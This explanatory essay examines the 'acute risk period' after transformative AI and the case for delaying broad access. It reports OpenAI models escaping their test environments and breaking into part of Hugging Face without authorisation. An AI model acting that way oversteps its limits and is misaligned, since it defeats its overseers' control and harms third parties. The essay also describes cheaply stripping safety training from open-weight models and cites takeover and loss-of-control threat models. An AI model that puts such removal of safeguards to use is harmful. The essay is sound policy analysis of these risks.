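# The acute risk period after transformative AI, and the argument that broad access should wait until it has passed

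## Background: what access to powerful AI means

Access to an AI system covers who may use it, which of its abilities they can use, and whether the developer can later withdraw that access. Developers make these decisions for each model. In November 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to make them for GPT-6 Cyber, a model it had built to find flaws in software and write working attacks on them. According to company figures reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026), OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Programmers and security specialists have searched both for flaws for years, so if the figures are accurate, few human teams could match the model.

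The skill serves both attackers and defenders, since testing a server's defences means trying the break-in that a criminal would try. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a handful of customers it had vetted, and planned to extend access within weeks to everyone in the upper tier of Daybreak, its programme for security professionals. Google and Anthropic run similar programmes. Anthropic's, which it describes in *Project Glasswing*, opened with Claude Mythos Preview.

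Releasing the model publicly and holding it back both have drawbacks. A public release would have given attackers the model while some of the flaws were perhaps still unpatched. It is unclear how many had been fixed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a report that the owners had patched all of them, whereas NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, was only beginning to release fixes. Holding the model back, however, hurts honest users. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak's lower tier left them worse off than attackers, who can download other models and remove the restrictions.

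### Transformative AI

GPT-6 Cyber is a specialist's tool. The debate about delaying access concerns something larger, transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set it out. Karnofsky thought the short definition left a great deal to judgement, so he added a longer one, which a system meets if it fits any of these descriptions:

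- It could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then becomes the main driver of such a change.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, for roughly what human workers cost.
- It is itself the main driver, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

A system could count as transformative AI even if it didn't resemble a human mind and lacked many human abilities. This makes the term looser than "artificial general intelligence", which means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can.

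The short definition is hard to use in decisions about access because it depends on effects, and a developer with a finished model cannot check what that model will do to the economy over the next few decades. The test about jobs depends on what the system can do, which a developer could at least try to measure before release. The industrial revolution is also a vague yardstick. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found it far from obvious what a change on that scale would amount to, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

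### Misuse, misalignment and concentration of power

People fear powerful AI for separate reasons, and a rule about access that reduces one danger can leave another alone or make it worse.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of AI tools that pharmaceutical researchers use to look for new medicines. Someone else could easily use the same tools to find new poisons for chemical weapons.

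An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped the closed environments where the company was testing them and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. Nobody had authorised the attack, and no outside user was involved.

Concentration of power is the danger that control of AI will give a few people power that nobody else can check. Surveillance is the clearest example. A government that spies on its population needs staff to read and listen, and Karnofsky imagined AI doing much of that work. A ruler with sole use of an AI that worked exactly as intended could watch everyone without needing the loyalty of thousands of officials.

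Other things being equal, widening access raises the risk of misuse but lowers the risk of concentration of power. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) puts this tension at the core of every decision about release. Misalignment fits the pattern less well, as the Hugging Face case shows. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts both everyday unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions, and it has no separate chapter on concentration of power.

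### The degrees of access

Access to an AI model comes in degrees, though public argument tends to treat it as a choice between open and closed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) rejects that choice as a false dichotomy, and Solaiman distinguished six levels of access. Five are enough for the question of delay, and they are ordered here by how much control the developer gives up.

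| Degree of access | What the developer can observe | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | All use, by its own staff | Everything | Everything |
| Approved partners, on the developer's servers | Requests and answers, with a known person or firm behind each | The model, its safeguards and the list of partners | Any partner's access |
| Public service with safeguards | Requests and answers, often from people it knows little about | The model and its safeguards, for all users at once | An account, an ability or the whole model |
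| Public service without safeguards | The same traffic | The same, including a late return of safeguards | The same, though harmful answers may already be out |
| Open weights | Little beyond the number of downloads | Only later versions | Nothing |

When a developer limits a system to internal use, it can examine the system fully, while outsiders see almost nothing of it. Google's image generator Imagen, one of the systems in Solaiman's survey, began at this level. Outsiders had to judge such systems by samples that the firms picked.

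A developer that gives access to approved partners gives up some secrecy and relies on controls instead. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity checks, monitoring, limits on permitted use and legal declarations, and from September 2026 the company required individual users to log in with a physical security key. A government may also decide which customers are approved. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI opened its model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. The company complied, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The controlling group is whoever decides who gets access, whether a developer, a government or a small coalition.

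A developer can completely withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did the same month. It took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Such a withdrawal prevents future use of a model but doesn't stop an attack that a user has already written with its help.

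The chatbots most people know are public services with safeguards. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026 and rated "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases the rating on the model's ability, with the right tools, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model widely with stronger protections, but *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company kept its full cyber abilities for a limited group of testers. One model can therefore be offered at two degrees of access at once. If "broad access" means that nearly anyone can use a system's full abilities, Astra's public launch did not provide it, at least for cyberattacks.

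How a service without safeguards would behave depends on which safeguards are removed. Some are filters around the model that screen requests. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the model. OpenAI compared the two using a set of requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% with Daybreak's lower tier of access, which removes the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. The test is OpenAI's own, but the gap is large enough to suggest that, for these requests, nearly all the restraint came from training. Neither kind of safeguard is fully reliable. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) said that users could get around the restrictions on most leading models of that time with text alone.

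A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers produced by its training. Anyone with those weights and enough computing power can run the model privately. This helps researchers a great deal, because they can examine and modify the model in ways that a chat window doesn't allow. But the developer can't see what people do with the model or recall the copies. Users can also quickly remove the refusals trained into it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments on this, including one in which Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable model from Meta. Kembery and colleagues argue that because copies cross borders, a poor decision in one country creates risks in all of them indefinitely.

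Once a model's weights leave the developer's servers, the release cannot be reversed, and limiting who receives them is weak protection against their spread. Meta offered the weights of an earlier model, LLaMA, to academic researchers and a few others, case by case. Seger and colleagues note that the weights were circulating publicly a week later. Stability AI meant to run its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days.

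A single scale of access hides some of this. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, propose a grid that pairs groups of users with styles of access, from a chat window to a download of the weights. A developer would judge each pairing separately and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing access. Kembery and Reed ask for special caution where access can't be withdrawn once granted.

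Developers can also release a system in steps, with a check between steps, which is called staged release. In 2019, OpenAI released four sizes of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, each larger than the last, while it and outside partners studied the effects.

### What "democratising AI" can mean

Much of the case for wide access rests on the word "democratise", which people use to mean quite different things. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings.

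Democratising the *use* of AI means making it easy for many people to use, which was Stability AI's stated purpose with Stable Diffusion. Democratising its *development* means letting more people help to build it, as when more than 1,000 volunteers around the world worked for a year on BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising *profits* means spreading the money that AI earns. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, for example, firms would bind themselves to donate part of their profits once these passed a threshold such as 1% of world economic output. Democratising *governance* means giving people affected by AI a say in how it is developed, used and shared, through referendums, public hearings or citizens' assemblies.

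Democratising the governance of AI can lead to restrictions on its use, because voters may choose them. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from running the drug-discovery tool themselves, while anyone might suffer from a poison it turned up. Voters in a referendum could choose to license a few laboratories to use it, on condition that the resulting medicines went to everyone who needed them. Democracies already accept rules of this sort for some medicines and for laboratories that handle hazardous materials.

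Seger and colleagues conclude that democratic governance of AI comes first, because wide use is worth having only if it suits the interests and values of the people it affects. That is open to dispute, since a majority can vote to deny a minority something it badly needs. A referendum also binds only one country, and they concede that existing democratic institutions cannot settle matters beyond the borders of democratic societies. It is easier to accept their advice that people say "broad accessibility" instead of "democratization" when they mean only that everyone should have the technology. OpenAI uses the word loosely when it speaks of "democratizing access" in a programme that admits only approved defenders.

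According to the argument for delay, transformative AI will begin an acute risk period, a limited time when the yearly chance of an irreversible catastrophe is far higher than it will be afterwards. On this view, only a developer or a small group should have powerful AI until that period ends, because waiting only postpones broad access, while the catastrophe could not be undone.

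## What the acute risk period is

The phrase "acute risk period" goes back to a fundraising appeal. In December 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI, asked donors for money and explained in the same post how it thought the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could go well. MIRI (2017) began with the outcome it wanted, asked what would most likely bring that about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do at the time. This produced eight steps, each of which depends on the one after it:

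1. Humanity reaches a good long-run future. MIRI thought nobody could yet say much about what that would be, and that anyone who rushed to fix one vision of it in place would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. Before that comes a stable period, in which people gain the knowledge and judgement to settle such questions.
3. Before the stable period, the acute risk period has to end, because people who make irreversible decisions under the threat of catastrophe are likely to make them badly.
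4. Some technology reduces the risk enough to end the period.
5. AGI systems help to develop that technology by carrying out a small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks.
6. Those systems are "minimal aligned AGI", with no more ability than the tasks need, since every further ability makes alignment harder.
7. The project that builds them has a long enough lead over its rivals to spend time on safety, and its developers understand what each part of the system is doing.
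8. Well before then, leading researchers steer towards kinds of AGI that are easy to understand and align. MIRI expected that most other kinds would take years of extra work to align afterwards, if anyone could do it at all.

MIRI didn't define the acute risk period beyond giving it this place in the chain, or name the technologies that might end it. The project it imagined would have strong security, trustworthy leadership and "research closure", meaning that it would keep its findings to itself, but MIRI didn't say when anyone else should get to use the AGI. The argument for delay sets that time, for broad access, at the end of the period.

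At least two readers mistook the eight steps for MIRI's own plan, and MIRI corrected them in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. The list described what probably happened if things turn out well, and MIRI was not trying to build AGI. A person can accept that description and still think a good outcome unlikely. MIRI also allowed that there were other, less likely paths worth some effort.

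The "minimal" in "minimal aligned AGI" describes the system's abilities. Some people had read the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI", as if developers should do the least safety work they could get away with and then deploy. MIRI wanted developers to work as hard as possible on alignment and also keep the system's abilities limited. It thought a good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turned out much smarter than intended.

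### When the period starts

In MIRI's account, AGI arrives partway through the acute risk period. The time pressure already existed in 2017, before anyone had built AGI, and MIRI expected AGI to be the first technology that could end the danger. In the argument for delay, the period begins later, when transformative AI arrives.

The starting date affects what a rule about access can do. Much of the danger before AGI comes from rival projects that hurry and neglect safety, and nobody can reduce it by restricting the use of a system that doesn't exist yet. The starting date also affects how to interpret the record so far. If the period was under way by 2017, humanity has come through at least nine years of it. If it starts with transformative AI, those years may provide no evidence about how dangerous it will be.

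Transformative AI is defined by its effects, which makes its arrival hard to date, so some writers start from what AI can do instead. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) place the start of the danger roughly where AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. Gan's (2026) economic model of slowing AI down, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outdoes top human experts at virtually all mental work. Gan takes these milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that a company going at full speed would need a year and a half to get from the first to the second.

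That year and a half covers a stage of development, and its end does not indicate safety. In Gan's model, an unprotected system becomes more dangerous as its abilities grow, so the danger is greatest at the point where the model ends.

### A hazard rate that is high and later falls

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard $H$ gives a probability of catastrophe of $1 - e^{-H}$. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe in that year is about 11%.

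The same formula can also convert a probability into a hazard. In its worked example, the AI Futures Project puts the probability of an irreversible loss of human control over AI at 75% for a full-speed takeoff, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386, or an average of 0.077 a month over 18 months. The 75% is one group's judgement, and it excludes misuse.

An acute risk period is a stretch of high hazard followed by a fall. A description of one has to include how high the hazard is, how long it stays high and what level it falls to, and the claim that "the risk is high now" covers only the first of these.

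The yearly risk can also be high without the total risk being unusual. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the inventions and upheavals of the last hundred years packed into ten, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. If every dangerous invention carried the same risk as before, the yearly risk would be ten times higher, but the total risk would be unchanged. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that fast progress is worse overall, but they expect decisions to suffer because people and institutions wouldn't speed up along with the technology. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the crisis negotiations, believed that a decision within twenty-four hours would have led to a far riskier course.

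They also list many dangers besides misaligned AI, including new weapons and a takeover by the people who control the most advanced systems. These risks may peak at different times. Solving alignment would remove one large source of danger, but the risk of a human takeover could still be rising.

The hazard also depends on access, which makes "the end of the period" ambiguous. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard is 0.1% a year while a controlling group keeps its AI to itself, but would rise to 5% a year if everyone could use the system. The hazard is low because access is restricted. For the argument about delay, the period is over only when the hazard would stay low *with access open*. Otherwise the group could announce that the danger had passed, open the system and bring the danger back.

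### The time of perils, the semi-anarchic default condition and the long reflection

The astronomer Carl Sagan coined the term "time of perils" for an older and broader idea. He imagined civilisations on many worlds discovering science and, through it, the means to destroy themselves. Some survive by limiting what their members may do, while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly described a "hinge of history", a few dangerous centuries that humanity might survive if it acted wisely. Toby Ord, who put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, also sees the present as uniquely dangerous.

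The acute risk period concerns AI and might last for years or decades. It could be a short, especially dangerous part of the time of perils, which lasts for centuries and covers every technology that could end civilisation, including engineered diseases and nuclear weapons.

Transformative AI might also end the longer period. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models the time of perils as an extra yearly death risk, which it estimates from forecasts of major pandemics. In that model, the extra risk lasts only as long as the current way of gaining knowledge, and transformative AI is one development that could end both. To combine the forecasts, the paper assumes that extinction can't happen once transformative AI exists, though it notes that the forecasters probably didn't believe this. The argument for delaying broad access assumes nearly the opposite, that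 the risk is acute after transformative AI arrives.

Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the world as being in a "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have little ability to stop individuals from secretly doing terrible things, no authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would cause mass destruction if they could. Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate a civilisation that stayed in this condition.

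The condition has no fixed duration. Humanity has lived in it throughout history, mostly without the technology that would make it fatal. It could keep the hazard high under open access. If one user in a hundred million wants to cause a catastrophe and the AI can bring it about, better alignment doesn't help, because the AI does what that user asks. But leaving the condition would not necessarily end the acute risk period. A well-policed world with a strong global authority could still lose control of a misaligned AI.

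The "long reflection" comes after the acute risk period. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future is best, before doing anything it can't undo. MIRI's stable period is similar, though MIRI also expected people to use the time to solve alignment for fully autonomous AGI. Confusing the long reflection with the acute risk period could make a delay in broad access much longer. A group that restricted AI until the acute risk had passed might do so for a decade, but waiting until humanity had finished reflecting could take centuries and would deny most people tools they might want to use for that reflection.

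### Thorstad's challenge

Philosophers who believe in a time of perils tend to assume that the danger will fall sharply and stay low. David Thorstad challenged this assumption in a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and then in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He argues against the claim that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value, using premises that its supporters accept.

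He starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value $v$ and the same risk $r$ of extinction. The expected value of the future is then $v(1-r)/r$, which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20% and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ adds only $fv$, never more than one century's worth, because those who survive face the same danger in every later century.

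A time of perils changes the result. Let the risk be $r$ for $N$ centuries and then drop to a lower level $r_l$. Cutting this century's risk by the fraction $f$ is now worth

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f\,r\,(1-r)^{N-1}\,V_{SAFE}, \qquad V_{SAFE} = v\,\frac{1-r_l}{r_l}.$$

The first term can't exceed $v$. Nearly all the value comes from the second term, the improved chance of reaching a safe future, which is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad calculates the value for a risk of 20% per century and a reduction of one tenth. The table gives some of his results, measured in centuries' worth of value, and adds a column for a single dangerous century, calculated from the same formula.

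| Risk per century afterwards | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

An acute risk period of years or decades fits within one century, so it easily passes Thorstad's test of shortness. The value of the effort then depends on the risk afterwards. In the column for one century, a tenfold fall in the later risk makes the effort worth ten times as much. If the later risk falls only to 1% a century, most of the supposed astronomical value disappears.

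Thorstad sees little reason to expect the risk to fall that far. People think the risk is high because technology has become so powerful, and future technology will be more powerful still, which on its face suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain how humanity will learn to manage more powerful technology, and Thorstad examines three such explanations.

The hope that humanity will grow wiser seems too vague to Thorstad. Uniting all nations is a more specific proposal, but he thinks it would do too little. Some countries already hold at least 5% of the world's people, so existential risk would matter at most twenty times as much to a world government as it does to theirs. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, rich societies spend more and more on safety until the risk fades away. Thorstad replies that the model ties danger to consumption, when most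 of it comes from new technology, and that real societies may not spend as wisely as the model requires. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but would do little against a misaligned AI or an engineered disease that could travel there too.

MIRI's route to safety isn't among the three. In a footnote, Thorstad mentions the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks, but he sets it aside as too large a subject for the paper. His argument therefore doesn't refute the idea that AI itself could end the acute risk period, though it does show how much AI would have to achieve to do so.

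In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall objects to treating superintelligent AI as a danger that recurs each century, because it may be a transition risk, which humanity faces once and either survives or doesn't. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a constant 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand years. Rendall finds this far too gloomy. He argues that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its competitors might hold down the other dangers as well, and that a 5 or 10% chance of something securing humanity's long-term survival is enough to make the future matter a great deal. When a reader asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, he answered that it was his subjective judgement.

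The distinction between one-time and continual dangers seems right, and it is the best reply to Thorstad's simple model. But it doesn't establish that AI is a one-time danger. Rendall concedes that some risk might persist after the transition unless a benign system gained a permanent lead.

In the comments on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that risk must have been low for most of human history, or nobody would be here. If it is high now, it will either stay high or fall again, and the commenter saw no strong reason to expect it to stay high. Another replied that risk might also rise steadily, swing back and forth or wander at random, and that many of these patterns leave it high. The first commenter accepted much of this but still thought a fall couldn't be extremely unlikely. Thorstad added that, in most models,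 humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if risk keeps shrinking exponentially or faster, and at a fast enough rate, because risk that levels off at a low value only delays catastrophe.

A delay in access can make sense even if risk falls by less than this. The decision depends on how much more danger broad access would add now than later. If the difference is large, waiting could spare billions of living people a serious risk, even if humanity died out five thousand years later. But some advocates would accept a long delay, even if people alive today lost a great deal, because the whole future of humanity is at stake. They rely on the value that Thorstad calculates, so they need to explain why the later risk would be so low.

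### Hard cases for the definition

The danger might never fall. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario of "mounting extinction risk", in which nobody acts to reduce the danger and the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Transformative AI makes consumption grow exponentially, so the hazard rate rises linearly. Extinction is then eventually certain, and faster growth brings it sooner.

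By the definition above, a world like this has no acute risk period, because no safer time follows. Waiting until the period ends would mean waiting forever, so an advocate of delay would have to defend permanent restriction on its own merits. People might not realize for a long time that they live in such a world, because a danger that never falls can look the same in its early years as one that later does.

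Each new model might also bring a new peak in risk. Gan separates two sources of danger, following Bostrom. *State hazard* comes from having a model of a given ability in the world, and it builds up with every month of use. *Step hazard* comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far abilities advance, regardless of how long that takes. During a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues. Slower progress adds state hazard because it spreads the same steps over more months.

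The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing, looks like a step hazard. Restricting public access would not have prevented it, and a company that keeps building stronger models in private still runs the same kind of risk.

Whether the peaks shrink depends on how far safety research on one model also protects against the next. Gan assumes that the knowledge largely carries over. In the paper's main scenario, without protection, the strongest model has a hazard about 57 times a proposed cap of roughly 1% a month. Bringing it under the cap means halving the hazard nearly six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months if a company uses all its computing power for safety research. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the hazard, so the figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements.

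If the knowledge carries over from one model to the next, it makes sense to speak of one acute risk period with several peaks, which ends when a new model no longer adds much danger. If it doesn't, each model has its own period. Developers could then give the public broad access to each model once they understood it, while holding back its successor. As long as progress continued, people would have access to powerful AI but never to the most powerful AI.

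The last difficulty is that people might recognise the period only in hindsight. Nobody can observe a hazard rate directly, and several years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about it. A decade without a catastrophe has a probability of about 90% if the hazard is 1% a year and about 60% if it is 5%, so it favours the lower rate by only one and a half to one. A controlling group that initially considered the two rates equally likely, and wanted odds of twenty to one in favour of the lower, would have to wait about 73 years without a catastrophe. Anyone looking back on the period will also have survived it, and may mistake good luck for safety. A group that means to open access within a decade or two therefore needs evidence of safety other than its own survival.

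## The argument that broad access should wait

The argument for delay grew out of a dispute over the founding of OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of documents made public through the two men's later lawsuit. When they announced OpenAI that December, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything it developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would also help a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and that many AIs, spread among many people, would restrain the occasional bad actor, but that nothing could restrain a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest.

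### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Within days, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) replied in *Should AI Be Open?* that Levy's question took too much for granted, because anyone able to use a superintelligent AI for evil would already have solved the harder problem of controlling it at all. Instead of Dr. Evil, he imagined a race between two researchers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test his system until he is confident in it. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and only wants to finish first.

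Dr. Good would lose an even race with Dr. Amoral because he takes time to test his system. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him a lead he could use for safety work. If Dr. Good publishes his work, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing. The least careful developer then determines how much time everyone has for testing.

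Alexander's conclusion depends on two conditions. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to superhuman ability too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. The other is that AI is hard to control, so testing a weak system is a poor guide to how a much stronger one will behave. He accepted that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness does what OpenAI wanted, because many people have roughly equal AIs and nobody gains too much power from owning the only one.

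He didn't think the danger of a monopoly justified the gamble. In his parable, people in 1920 fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and post the instructions to every household. This prevents the monopoly, but the world blows up within a week. He also argued that if AI improves slowly, a government will notice when a firm is growing too powerful and can regulate it or break it up. A firm could escape this only if its AI overtook the US military before anyone could respond, and publishing the research would be most dangerous if AI could do that. This second argument relies on the government to restrain whoever holds the AI, so it fails if the government itself holds it.

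On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay, warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger, and asked for counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints the thread from the court record. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, summarised the essay's argument for his colleagues and conceded much of it. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he said, and it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything until then would help with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

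OpenAI (2024) published the exchange when Musk sued, as evidence he had understood that its mission didn't require giving AGI away. The body of its post ends the quotation before the remark about recruitment.

Sutskever planned to share less as the danger approached and spread the benefits afterwards, which is close to the argument for delay. But he meant to spread them once AI was built, which is about when the acute risk period begins according to the argument for delay. He also promised people the *fruits* of AI, such as new medicines, which they can have without access to the system.

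### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was the first academic treatment. It examined what happens when developers publish their code and scientific ideas as promptly as they can. Bostrom found the short-term effects mostly good, because more people can use existing techniques at little cost. He found the long-term effects harder to judge and sorted them under two problems. The *control problem* is how to build AI that does what its designers intend. The *political problem* is how to get the people who control such AI to use it for the common good.

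Bostrom worried mainly that openness would leave developers almost level near the end of the race. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead has time to do this, while one that is a few weeks ahead may be overtaken by someone less careful. The same applies if safety makes the AI perform worse. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, its developer can accept the slowdown only if no rival is close behind. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

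On the political problem, Bostrom saw an advantage in openness because it would make it less likely that a small group takes control of the future. But he thought it would also make a "singleton" less likely, meaning a world order with a single top-level decision-making body that can settle global disputes. He feared that without one, somebody would eventually use a technology that made attack much easier than defence, which is also the worry behind his later paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He judged that, on balance, the political effects of a tighter race would increase existential risk.

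Bostrom was also not persuaded by Altman's hope that many AIs would check one another. AIs that different laboratories build from the same published code may share the same flaw and fail together. Even a stable balance between AIs might not benefit people. Bostrom pointed out that many competing humans coexisted, and that this did little to help the other hominid species.

Bostrom was writing about publishing research, and his conclusions apply only partly to access. Publishing a model's weights gives rivals a finished system to build on. A chat service gives away much less, though rivals can train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation.

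Bostrom also considered having a laboratory start open and close later. Anything it publishes many years before advanced AI will have spread by then, so early openness brings benefits with little risk to safety. But openness was supposed to reassure people that nobody would monopolise AI, and a policy that the laboratory can reverse doesn't do that. The argument for delay has the same weakness. A controlling group that promises to open access after the danger has passed can break its promise, and by then it may have the most powerful technology in the world. Bostrom thought that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share in the benefits whoever wins, so rivals who don't believe the promise will keep racing.

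Some forms of openness carry little of this risk. Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques and a project's goals. In *Clopen AI*, a response to Alexander's essay and an early version of Bostrom's paper, Krakovna (2016) suggested that a developer might publish the code that defines an AGI's goals while withholding the code that makes it good at achieving them. The public could then check whose values the system served, but could not run it.

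### Five premises

Nobody in this exchange stated the whole argument for delay. Alexander opposed publication without saying when it might become safe, and Bostrom analysed the race without proposing a date for opening access. MIRI supplied the idea of a period that ends. A reconstruction from their texts needs five premises:

1. Broad access during the acute risk period raises the chance of catastrophe.
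2. Control by a small group is less dangerous.
3. The group can hold access back for long enough.
4. Humanity can end the period and recognise that it has ended.
5. Waiting costs less than it saves.

If all five are true, the controlling group should not allow broad access until the period is over.

The first premise covers both misuse and loss of control. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* states it forcefully, calling the release of AGI one of the most irresponsible acts in history. *AGI in a vulnerable world* describes a case where the premise would clearly hold, in which many people can build AGI and an unsafe one is much easier to build than a safe one. Thousands of people would then have the same advantage as Dr. Amoral.

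Someone can accept this and still oppose restriction, because the group in control might misjudge its system or use it to seize power. The second premise therefore requires comparing the total risk under restricted access with the total risk under broad access.

"Long enough", in the third premise, depends on how long the danger lasts. Two years of secrecy would be enough if the danger lasted two years, but would only postpone the trouble if it lasted twenty. If restriction is certain to fail early, its value depends on whether people can use the extra time to prepare.

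The fourth premise combines two claims, since someone could end the danger without being able to show that it was over. A group that could never show this would have no principled way to decide when to open access, and a temporary restriction would gradually become permanent.

The last premise is partly about values. Concern for future generations favours a longer wait. But Bostrom pointed out that almost 1% of people die each year, so anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want the benefits of superintelligence soon.

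### Three versions of the argument

Advocates of delay can disagree about how much to withhold and who should control it. In the strong version, one project keeps everything to itself, including the model, the research behind it and all its abilities. The project MIRI imagines, with its "research closure", comes closest to this. A single project with a long lead has time for safety work and few places where secrets can leak.

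The strong version also depends the most on the character and competence of a few people. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* warns that a hurried group might wrongly believe its AI is aligned, and that if the AI *is* aligned, the group could use it to take over the US government and later the world. An advocate of the strong version has to explain what would stop the group, and good intentions at the start seem a weak answer.

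The moderate version allows a few approved holders, such as companies, government agencies and vetted customers. They can inspect one another's work, and none of them has a monopoly. But each new holder is another place the system might leak from, and rival holders may still race. OpenAI briefly used this approach when it launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026, admitting only customers the US government had approved. According to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he disliked having the government pick the customers.

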